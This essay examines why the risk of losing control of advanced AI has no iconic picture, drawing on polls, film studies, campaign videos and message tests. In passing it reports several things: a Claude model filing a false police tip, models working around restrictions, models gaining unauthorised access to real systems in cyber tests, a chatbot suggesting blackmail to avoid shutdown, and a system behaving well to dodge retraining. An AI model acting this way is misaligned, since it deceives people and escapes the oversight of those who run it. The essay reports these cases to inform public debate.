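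Even a firm link wouldn't show that films cause the belief, because someone who already expects a takeover may find *The Terminator* more realistic. And the clearer results don't fit the idea that films make people afraid. Among people who were either optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future, 83% of those who found AI on screen realistic were optimistic, compared with 64% of those who didn't. Those who found it realistic were also less likely to say that AI could replace jobs or carry out surveillance.

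One explanation is that AI on screen is often friendly. When asked what pictures from entertainment came to mind, more survey respondents named helpful robots (647) than killer robots (527). A viewer who takes *Star Wars* as a guide to the future may look forward to having a loyal droid. The critics may be right that films give people odd ideas about AI, but those ideas include being friends with it. People who found screen AI realistic had about four times the odds of thinking they could have an affectionate relationship with an AI.

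### Groundless fear or a joke?

The worry that robot pictures spread groundless fear depends on two claims. The first is that the pictures frighten people, and the evidence for this is weak. Bingaman and colleagues found no average effect on support, though they didn't measure fear itself. Obozintsev studied how people respond to messages about AI and found that killer robots and threatening computers from entertainment seemed to shape participants' understanding of AI. That doesn't show that participants were afraid of them.

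The second claim, that the fear is groundless, is true of the fear that an android will attack. But a person could also look at a Terminator and conclude that very capable AI might escape human control, which some leading AI researchers also believe. Her concern would be reasonable, but the picture would be a poor basis for it. She might expect the wrong warning signs, and stop worrying when she learned how clumsy most humanoid robots are.

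The opposite worry, that robots make a serious risk look silly, has even less direct evidence, but it is plausible. *The Day After Tomorrow* left viewers more concerned about climate change but made them think extreme events were less likely. Similarly, a Terminator picture might alarm readers for a moment and then lead them to dismiss the warning as something that happens in films. The silliness may be part of the appeal for people who debate these subjects. Carpenter, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, observes that science fiction jokes can ease the tension in a heated argument about weapons. This probably helps people who already take the subject seriously more than those who have never thought about it.

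Some campaigners think fiction is worth the risk. The Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares argues in *The 'Black Mirror' spectre and autonomous weapons* that imagined futures help the public think about new weapons, just as invented scenarios help armed forces plan. The long diplomatic argument over autonomous weapons also suggests that images of killer robots don't make serious discussion impossible. Nadibaidze reports that delegates arriving at a conference on regulating the weapons in Vienna in April 2024 saw a cut-out metal robot. But diplomats spend years on the details, so their example may not apply to newspaper readers, who may give the subject only a few seconds.

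Both worries could be right about different people. If the Terminator frightened some participants in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment into opposing AI and made others laugh off the danger, the two effects could have cancelled out in the average. A better test would show the same written warning with a Terminator, a photograph of a data centre or no picture, then ask separately how bad an AI catastrophe would be, how likely it is and whether the warning seemed serious. Answers to a single question about support for AI can't show whether a reader is simply not worried or dismisses the danger as science fiction.

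## Why does the risk from advanced AI have no polar bear?

Researchers who worry about catastrophic AI risk mostly fear that a company will build a system much more capable than people, with a goal its makers didn't intend, and that nobody will be able to stop it. Huge numbers of people could then die, or humanity could permanently lose control.

Readers take a picture of a robot to mean that an article is about AI, but no photograph stands for the risk from advanced AI. Part of the reason is that nobody can photograph something that hasn't happened. But a full-scale nuclear war hasn't happened either, and almost everyone knows what a mushroom cloud means, so there must be another reason.

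### Nothing to point a camera at

Doyle argues that a photograph can only show harm that has already begun. This is a bigger problem for people warning about AI than it was for Greenpeace. A picture of the crack in the Larsen B ice shelf could still serve as a warning, but a photograph of people permanently losing control of AI would come too late to warn anyone.

Climate change does its damage gradually, and campaigners can photograph each stage. People might lose control of AI gradually or with very little warning, and nobody knows which is more likely. It could happen gradually if companies and governments let software make more and more of their decisions until they could no longer manage without it, but a photograph of one of those steps would show an office with a few empty desks. A sudden loss of control would also offer little to photograph beforehand. If a system with the wrong goal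 could predict that its makers would retrain it, it would have a reason to behave well until they could no longer do so.

Software also has no body or habitat. A picture of a polar bear on a small floe shows both the animal and the ice it is losing. A language model may be running in several data centres at once, and a photograph of one shows a large building full of computers. The building would look the same if the model inside had started working against its owners. Carbon dioxide is just as hard to see, but people can photograph the melting ice it causes.

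Pictures of data centres can illustrate other problems. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) mentions a poll in which 72% of people opposed an AI data centre in their community. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres became prominent in major political races that autumn. A photograph of a half-built data centre beside a row of houses could easily become a symbol of AI, but it would probably make people think of land and electricity bills rather than extinction.

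Extinction would also kill everyone, so no particular person can represent the victims. A portrait of any passer-by would show a potential victim, but nothing in it would suggest AI.

Other harms from AI have individual victims, such as Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide led to a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the press covered suicides like his in late August 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low even after hundreds of experts signed a public warning in 2023. The timing suggests that a story about one boy can attract attention that a warning about humanity can't. But the story also involved a grieving family and a product that millions of people use, so the search figures don't show how much it mattered that he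 was an identifiable person.

### A form on a police website

Much of the evidence that AI systems can escape their makers' control is text. On 18 July 2026, a Claude model made by the AI company Anthropic was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip ended up in the site's spam, and the police learned of it more than eleven weeks later, when Anthropic told them, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

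The article's only photograph of the subject is from February, five months before the incident, and shows Anthropic's web pages and logos on a computer screen. The Winnipeg Free Press used the same picture with its copy of the story, Anderson's (2026) *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. It's hard to think of a better one. A photograph of a detective would have shown who should have received the tip rather than what sent it, and a screenshot of the form would have looked the same if a prankster had filled it in.

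The false tip did little harm. But Anthropic said that in most of the incidents it disclosed that week, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task. That is a very mild version of what some researchers fear, so these incidents could count as early instalments, like the crack in the ice shelf, though a reader needs several paragraphs to understand why they matter.

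In a more serious set of incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in July, some of its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Axios illustrated its report, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), with a drawing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company had to search those written records to find the models that had reached the open internet. The evidence was in text, whereas photographers could see the cloud from a nuclear weapons test from miles away.

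Editors can use photographs of people who are worried about AI. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an article about an opinion poll, has a picture of a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall. A handful of articles can't show what editors usually choose. If they often choose protesters, the pictures may not help the protesters much, since the Climate Visuals discussion groups disliked most pictures of climate protests.

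### Do people avoid the thought?

Trippenbach and colleagues look to the audience for an explanation. They want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation, and they argue that three psychological barriers make extinction a poor subject for a campaign. Extinction did worst in their own test of messages, which seems to support them. But the psychological research behind all three barriers was on other subjects.

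The first barrier is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, which psychologists have developed since the 1980s, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by playing down or rejecting the message. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on conversations about cancer care and on advertising, but none on AI.

The polls on AI don't fit this barrier very well. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. People may admit this to a pollster and then put it out of their minds. But nuclear war is at least as strong a reminder of death, and enormous crowds protested against the threat of it in the early 1980s, so avoidance alone can't explain why a danger fails to mobilise people.

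The second barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, up from half an hour four months ago. Someone who expects the length to grow by half an hour every four months will predict seven-hour tasks in four years. If the length instead doubles every four months, it will double 12 times and reach 4,096 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

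Experiments since 1975 have found this mistake even in highly educated people. It doesn't depend on the subject, so it probably applies to AI as well. Photographs can't correct it because they don't show how fast anything is growing. But people can find the pace alarming without calculating the growth. In the poll Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

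The third barrier is that the danger has nothing to do with people's own experience. Trippenbach and colleagues base this on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves. This is the least direct evidence for any of the barriers, because people can remember something without caring about it.

Even so, the claim seems right. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that losing jobs was his main worry about AI. He said he could "just see a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" running up and down the interstate highway. He could picture the danger without a photograph because he already knew the road and the work. Nobody has comparable memories to help them imagine losing control of AI.

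Trippenbach and colleagues do have some evidence about AI itself. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. This low *issue ranking* (AI's place among other public problems) doesn't show that these barriers caused it. People may have thought a catastrophe unlikely, as other research cited in the paper suggests, or not known what they could do about it. A researcher could test the first barrier by giving people the same warning about losing control of AI, with and without a sentence about everyone dying.

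### Hiroshima and *The Day After*

Nuclear war would also threaten everyone, and it has never happened on the scale people fear most. But photographers recorded what single bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and decades of nuclear tests produced pictures of mushroom clouds. Mushroom clouds became so familiar that Doyle saw one in the glowing sun on the cover of a Greenpeace climate report.

Trippenbach and colleagues discuss nuclear weapons in a footnote because the 1983 television film *The Day After* looks like an exception to their argument. The film showed a nuclear attack on ordinary people in Kansas, and they credit it with changing opinion and policy. They explain that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is a good answer about personal experience, but it doesn't explain why the fear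 of death didn't drive viewers away.

ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983, and Euronews' *The nuclear war film that changed Reagan's mind* (2023) puts the audience at more than 100 million people in nearly 39 million households. According to GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), the Defense Department would help with the production only if the script made clear that the Soviet Union had attacked first, and the film-makers refused.

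*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes random national telephone surveys conducted before and after the film on the evening of its broadcast. The film did not transform people's views of nuclear war or nuclear weapons. The researchers also found no sign of a new movement in messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups. The one surprising change was a rise in support for President Reagan, though many viewers might have been expected to blame his arms build-up.

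Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much larger effects on other measures. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more on people's minds, and people were more likely to intend to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched. But people also felt less able to make a difference and rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower.

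The two studies are compatible, since a film can make people think about a danger without changing their minds about policy. The drop in self-efficacy resembles the effect that O'Neill and colleagues attributed to pictures of floods. Yet these people still intended to do more even though they felt less able to help, so a frightening picture that lowers self-efficacy isn't necessarily a failure. It is unclear whether many of them acted on those intentions, since Crossen and colleagues found no new movement.

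It's also unclear how much of this the film caused. Many of the changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who hadn't watched it. Schofield and Pavelchak credit the publicity around the film, which is plausible. But in the same week, American missiles began to arrive in West Germany and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva, and either event could have made people more anxious. The fear of nuclear war also predates the film. In a University of Chicago master's thesis, Powell cites surveys in which the feeling that war was imminent had peaked in 1982.

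The film's most important viewer may have been Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast. He wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed", Mental Floss reports. The same entry concludes that America must do all it can to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war. He could have written that before he saw the film, so the entry does little to support Euronews's claim that the film changed his mind.

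### Climate change once had no photographs either

AI risk may lack a well-known picture only because it is at an earlier stage than climate change. In 1990 people complained that nobody could see global warming, and within a decade Greenpeace had its pictures of ice. Field's 1941 photograph of Muir Glacier became evidence about the climate only after scientists had explained what was happening. A picture that will one day represent AI risk may also exist already.

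This objection is partly right. The argument so far explains why no such photograph exists now, but it can't show that none ever will. Still, the ice had visibly changed before scientists agreed on the cause, while a photograph of a row of servers shows no change for them to explain.

A smaller disaster could supply the missing picture. If an AI agent shut down a city's power against its owners' wishes, photographers could capture dark streets and crowded hospitals. Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries in Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, that it will take a crisis to make AI an important issue to the public.

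### Could an invented picture do the job?

An icon doesn't have to be a photograph. The bear in *An Inconvenient Truth* was computer-animated, and the black-and-yellow radiation sign warns of something nobody can see. The lack of a real event is therefore a much better explanation for why AI risk has no photographic evidence than for why it has no symbol.

But the famous invented pictures drew on real ones. Viewers of Gore's film knew that polar bears and melting ice existed, and viewers of *The Day After* knew about Hiroshima. Someone who sees a Terminator has no such real example to compare it with. The radiation sign works because people already accept that radiation is dangerous, so a designed symbol for AI risk might remind people who are already worried without convincing anyone else.

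This could change as real incidents accumulate. Ortutay and Sanders describe AI evading human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. A film about an AI that escapes its makers might affect viewers differently if they had read about real models breaking into real systems that summer.

### The autumn of 2026

Concern about AI also rose without an icon, which is the strongest objection to the idea that AI risk needs one. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Within days a senior safety researcher publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. A blog post, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), reports that major news organisations around the world covered the warnings.

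In early summer, 27% of voters told Jain's pollsters that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. By 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) was reporting a majority. Answers depend heavily on the question, so the difference does not necessarily show a dramatic change in opinion. The table adds the Quinnipiac result, an October 2025 poll that SmarterArticles cites, and one from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*.

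| Date of poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| March 2026 | They are concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| May–June 2026 | AI is likely to make humanity extinct (registered voters) | 27% |
| September 2026 | They are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

A pollster has to ask the same question twice to measure a change, so polls that asked different questions can't show that fear of extinction halved by the early summer and then nearly tripled. Answers to the repeated questions changed less dramatically. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that in March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after the resignations, Quinnipiac found 53%, practically no change.

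Worry about extinction in particular did increase, but mainly among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Two polls three years apart can't show how much of the rise came in autumn 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18–21 September, supports a recent rise, at least in its headline.

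An earlier rise in concern is better documented. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT became popular. It was still 52% in June 2026. No famous photograph explains that jump. Using chatbots, or reading about them, was apparently enough to make people more concerned.

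The September warnings may have worked because of who gave them. A photograph of a cracked ice shelf persuades people partly because they don't have to trust the photographer, but readers of a resignation letter have to trust its author. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may find a researcher who criticises his own employer easier to believe, since he has something to lose by speaking.

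AI was still a low-ranking issue when Americans voted in November. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. But *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran mattered most to voters, and EconoTimes reports that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in another survey.

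In Jain's poll from before the resignations, believing extinction was likely seemed to have little effect on voters' priorities. 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only about 2% of voters both thought so and put AI among their top two issues. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with 6% of all voters. The figures are rounded, so the true share could be a few points higher or lower, but it would still be small.

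A famous photograph might change that, though it is hard to tell from climate change how much pictures matter. People in the Seismic Foundation's survey ranked climate change above AI, but climate change has had floods, treaties and more than thirty years of news coverage as well as pictures of polar bears.

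## What pictures have been tried for AI risk, and do they work?

People who warn about AI have tried a film about killer drones, a drawing of a monster with a smiley face, charts, protests, YouTube videos and the faces of two teenagers who died. Several of these reached millions of people, but there is very little evidence about whether they changed anyone's mind. The two most useful tests of messages about AI risk used only words. In one, stories about a single victim raised concern slightly more than statistics did. In the other, messages about extinction ranked last.

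### Drones that recognise faces

Stuart Russell decided to make a film after a senior official at the US Defense Department misunderstood his concern about autonomous weapons. The official said his experts saw no risk of the weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that he was worried instead that an attacker could launch as many of these weapons as he could buy, because a weapon that picks its own targets needs no pilot.

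The film, *Slaughterbots*, lasts just under eight minutes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, paid for it. A chief executive on a stage shows his audience a drone that fits in his hand, recognises faces and carries an explosive charge. The drone blows open a mannequin's skull. Terrorists then get hold of the drones and use them for mass killings. The drones are all computer-generated.

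*AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) reports that Russell presented the film in Geneva that November, during United Nations talks on conventional weapons. Three weeks later, Crowder put its YouTube audience in the hundreds of thousands. *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (Future of Life Institute, 2021) claimed that the film had more than 70 million views. The press release doesn't explain how the views were counted, so the figure deserves the same caution as the claim that the starving bear reached 2.5 billion people.

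CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, excerpts an article in which its weapons expert Paul Scharre calls the film "very much science fiction". He thought the slick production helped to hide its leaps of logic. The film-makers answered him point by point. Scharre replied that people who agree about what the technology can do may still disagree about how it is likely to play out, partly for political and social reasons (excerpted in CNAS, 2018).

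*Slaughterbots* is unusually believable for an invented picture because it combines two things viewers had already seen, toy drones and software that recognises faces. That is why people can have such a narrow disagreement about it, which they could not have about the Terminator. But the drones do what people tell them to, so a viewer who found the film completely convincing might want a ban on autonomous weapons and still have learned nothing about losing control of AI.

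### A monster with a smiley face

Another picture does try to show what worries researchers about the software itself. The earliest known version, according to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, is a drawing that the Twitter user @TetraspaceWest posted on 30 December 2022. It shows two shoggoths, shapeless, eye-covered monsters from a horror story by H. P. Lovecraft. One stands for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The other is the same monster with a smiley face attached, and stands for GPT-3 after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, people rate a model's answers, and the model learns to give more of the kind they like.

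The joke's serious point is that a chatbot's friendly manner comes from the last part of its training, so it may tell us little about how the rest of the system works.

The drawing got about 600 likes in two months. In February 2023 Elon Musk posted a version that got 72,000 likes before he deleted it. The New York Times also ran an article about the creature that year. RLHF Book, an online textbook on this kind of training, shows shoggoth stickers from a party at an AI conference in December 2025. It describes the meme as stronger than ever, though people now use it more to express how little anyone understands these models.

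In *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), Farrell interprets the picture as an attempt to capture the strangeness of a system that seems to have a personality but consists of statistics about words. The historian Antoinette Burton suggests in *The Octopus Is Back* (2024) that the octopus-like versions caught on because an octopus looks both intelligent and stealthy. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) calls the metaphor an expression of "visceral aversion" that doesn't help people understand language models, which can no more be cold-hearted than atoms can be hot.

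This criticism is partly right, since a monster suggests malice as much as a robot with red eyes does. But the smiley face also suggests that good behaviour might be only a surface, which robot pictures don't. The larger problem is that the drawing needs so much explanation. Someone who has never read Lovecraft and doesn't know how companies train chatbots will see an octopus in a mask. O'Neill and Hulme found that climate icons chosen by experts failed to engage non-experts, and the shoggoth seems likely to fail in the same way.

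### A line that goes up

Charts are better than photographs at showing how fast something is changing. The best-known chart of AI progress comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* explains that the vertical axis shows how long people take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. If a model succeeds at 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 10% of day-long tasks, its "time horizon" is two hours.

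Readers can easily misread this as meaning that the model can do any two-hour job, or that it works for two hours at a time. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes a METR employee as saying that "people are reading too much into the graph". Transformer's article criticizes the chart more strongly, arguing that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too small and unrepresentative a group of people. It also expresses concern that the chart spread so easily despite these problems.

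METR (2026) acknowledges that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. It also acknowledges that it would struggle to measure the tasks that a model almost never fails. If 2% of the test tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and METR would have to report that every model's time horizon at 99% reliability was zero. These problems make the line harder to read precisely, but they cast little doubt on the rapid improvement, which anyone who has used the models for long tasks can see.

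A chart like this might well get people's attention. In the Q-sorts, a graph of rising temperatures did fairly well at making climate change feel important. But hardly anyone welcomes a hotter planet, while rising AI ability looks like good news to an investor or a patient hoping for a new drug, and an AI company could use the same chart in an advertisement with a new caption.

### Data centres and a small crowd

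Some campaigners see the public's opposition to data centres as an opportunity. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, a former television producer whose main worry is extinction, says AI safety advocates should seek out people worried about data centres or about their children. He calls these concerns "side roads".

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, warns in the same article that demands that draw a crowd don't necessarily make good policy. A ban on new data centres is one example. If one county refuses a data centre, the company can build it in another, and the model it trains there will be just as dangerous.

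Protests about superintelligence have also produced few useful pictures. In March 2026, protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco office demanded an end to the AI race. An AI-generated picture of the event showed a dense crowd and a pink-haired woman shouting into a megaphone in front of a banner that read "SAVE OUR JOBS". The actual crowd was between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them men. One carried a sign saying "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", which only makes sense to people who know GPUs are the chips that run AI.

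The fake picture was probably the more effective of the two, since a passer-by could understand the banner at once. But it was about a different subject, and an organisation that used it would give its opponents an easy way to discredit the real protest.

### Borrowing an audience

By April 2026, groups worried about AI were paying people with large audiences to make videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* gives these viewing figures. ControlAI is a British campaign group, SciShow is a popular science channel, and Species is a YouTube channel about the dangers of AI.

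| Video | Views |
|---|---|
| Species, on a chatbot that suggested blackmail in a test | 10 million |
| Trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc* | 5.8 million |
| SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored | 1.8 million |
| Another video that ControlAI paid for | 1.6 million |
| Every video on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 | Just over 8,000 |

The difference between the last row and the others shows how much a video's publisher matters. The Future of Life Institute had also funded 30 projects by then, and said on its website that it planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work.

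A video's title matters too. The Species video described an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. It did poorly at first. Its maker, Drew Spartz, then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video became popular. The new title probably helped, though YouTube may have started recommending the video for some other reason. The new title also made the video sound like a crime story, when the events took place in a test.

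View counts don't measure what viewers concluded. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind the SciShow episode, told the newspaper he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Nearly two million people watched the episode, and they may have come away with his view or with ControlAI's.

### Two teenagers

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, both died by suicide, and news reports linked their deaths to chatbots. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, participants repeatedly mentioned the two boys as examples of the worst that AI could do.

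Online searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in October 2024 and August 2025, when the press covered the deaths of Setzer and Raine. They also rose in April 2023, after the death of a Belgian man whose name the press didn't publish. So a story can make people look for more information without showing them a face.

Campaigners should ask the family before using such a portrait, and explain how they plan to use it. Parents who speak to reporters because they want safer chatbots haven't agreed to appear in a campaign about human extinction, and their son can no longer consent. Prominent coverage of a suicide can also lead vulnerable people to imitate it, so there is reason for restraint even when the parents agree.

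### One victim or a statistic

Tabi Ward and her colleagues tested whether the identifiable victim effect applies to AI. They wrote short stories, without pictures, about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the use of AI to design chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. In the United States, Britain and Australia, 1,794 people each read one version and reported how concerned they were about AI risks before and after reading it.

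Every story raised concern. Stories about a single victim raised it more, but only by about 0.06 points on the researchers' scale, which is a very small effect. The earlier research also found a tiny average effect for identifiable victims. Participants found the stories about one person more vivid, and this accounted for about two thirds of the difference, though the researchers didn't vary vividness separately.

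The most compelling story was about someone killed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. Unlike the others, it was set in the future and didn't come from a news report. This suggests that an invented victim can work in warnings about dangers that haven't happened yet. A story about losing control of AI would be harder to write, though. Readers already know that nerve agents kill people, but they would need to know why an AI might turn against its makers before a character's death made sense.

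### The best and worst of four messages

Trippenbach and colleagues tested written messages on a wider range of subjects. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, a person saw four of the messages at random and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition.

With this best-worst method, two choices reveal most of a person's ranking. Suppose a woman sees messages about jobs, children, inequality and extinction, and picks jobs as best and extinction as worst. She has ranked jobs above the other three, and children and inequality above extinction, which settles five of the six possible comparisons. Only the order of children and inequality remains unknown.

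The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. A message shown 1,000 times and chosen 400 times as best and 150 times as worst would score 0.25. Every question produces one best and one worst, so the scores balance out around zero. Some theme has to come last, even if all 18 messages would have persuaded people to sign.

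| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest |
| Inequality | More often worst than best |
| Mental health | More often worst than best, mainly because of one message |
| Existential risk | Lowest |

The message that lowered the mental health theme's score was about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero. With only three messages per theme, one poor message can make a whole subject look unpopular, and the same could be true of extinction. But extinction came last or second last in most population groups, which would be surprising if the wording were the only problem. People aged 18 to 24 were an exception and placed it fourth.

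Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, perhaps because people find it easier to believe in a weapon. Since both kinds of message are about death on an enormous scale, the difference is another reason to doubt that people reject extinction messages just because they avoid thinking about death.

The message that did best in this comparison may still not lead people to act politically, for example by going to a town hall meeting. In the focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

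Trippenbach and colleagues work on campaigns of this kind. Two of them are at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The result supports the strategy they recommend, so an independent replication would be useful. They suggest adding pictures to future tests, which would show whether a portrait or a picture of a data centre changes the ranking.

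### From the harm shown to the harm feared

People who see a portrait of Adam Raine may only want companies to make chatbots safer for teenagers, much as people who see a picture of a polar bear may only want to help the bear. This matters a lot if the campaigner is mainly worried about human extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that an outcry about suicides could lead governments to require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could then use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They compare this to environmental policy, where worries about dirty air, wildlife and energy gradually merged into one political cause. They admit that this might not happen and that campaigns could lead only to parental controls or age limits.

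Some of these measures would carry over better than others. Whistleblower protection helps an employee who has seen any kind of danger, but a safety test designed around teenagers' conversations wouldn't reveal whether a model would sabotage its makers' attempts to retrain it. A company might also use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it to the public, and a test that the law requires only before release would then come too late.

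Concern about AI-related suicide may spread to concern about extinction. Searches for "AI extinction" rose in August 2025, during a much larger surge in searches about AI and suicide, and Trippenbach and colleagues think the two were connected. But the rise was small, and people may search for a term without being worried about it.

### Do the two worries compete?

Some critics fear the opposite, that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that disputes this view, quotes a Nature editorial that told people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

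*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing similar across topics.

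The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the expected impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance, and the margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

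So the two worries don't seem to compete much, at least in the minutes after reading a few headlines. People in every group also thought present harms more likely than catastrophe. But newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so the two worries could still compete for attention there, even if individuals can hold both.

The main article doesn't report whether headlines about present harms made people more concerned about catastrophe. Campaigners who use present harms to raise concern about catastrophe need to know this. The experiments included a group that read such headlines, and Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so another researcher could find out without recruiting new participants.

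### Saying that everyone might die

Other campaigners prefer to state the danger directly. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded the research group Palisade, told the Inquirer that technical terms mean nothing to people he meets in bars and airports. When he says "I think we might all die", they ask him to explain. The arguments for this approach are that it is honest and that people who have never heard of the danger can't ask their government to prevent it.

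*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) offers some evidence that a public event about AI risk can persuade people. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then put objections to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people who came, 89 answered the same survey before and afterwards. They estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

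The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

These people had chosen to attend an evening talk about human extinction, and they thought extinction about as likely as not before Soares began. Some may have given higher numbers afterwards because they had just spent an hour listening to him. Soares also co-wrote the study. But the newcomers show that a blunt message doesn't drive everyone away.

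The Harvard survey and the best-worst test don't contradict each other, because the survey measured what willing listeners believed after an hour of argument, while the test measured which single sentence people found most compelling. Campaigners can reasonably talk about extinction on an hour-long podcast, but on a poster they would probably do better with jobs or children.

Some people in the industry think the direct message is dangerous. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and an OpenAI executive was among those who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Transformer replies that decades of dire warnings about climate change haven't led to the violence we might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. One attack doesn't settle the matter, but it's a good reason for campaigners to tell frightened people about something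 peaceful they can do.

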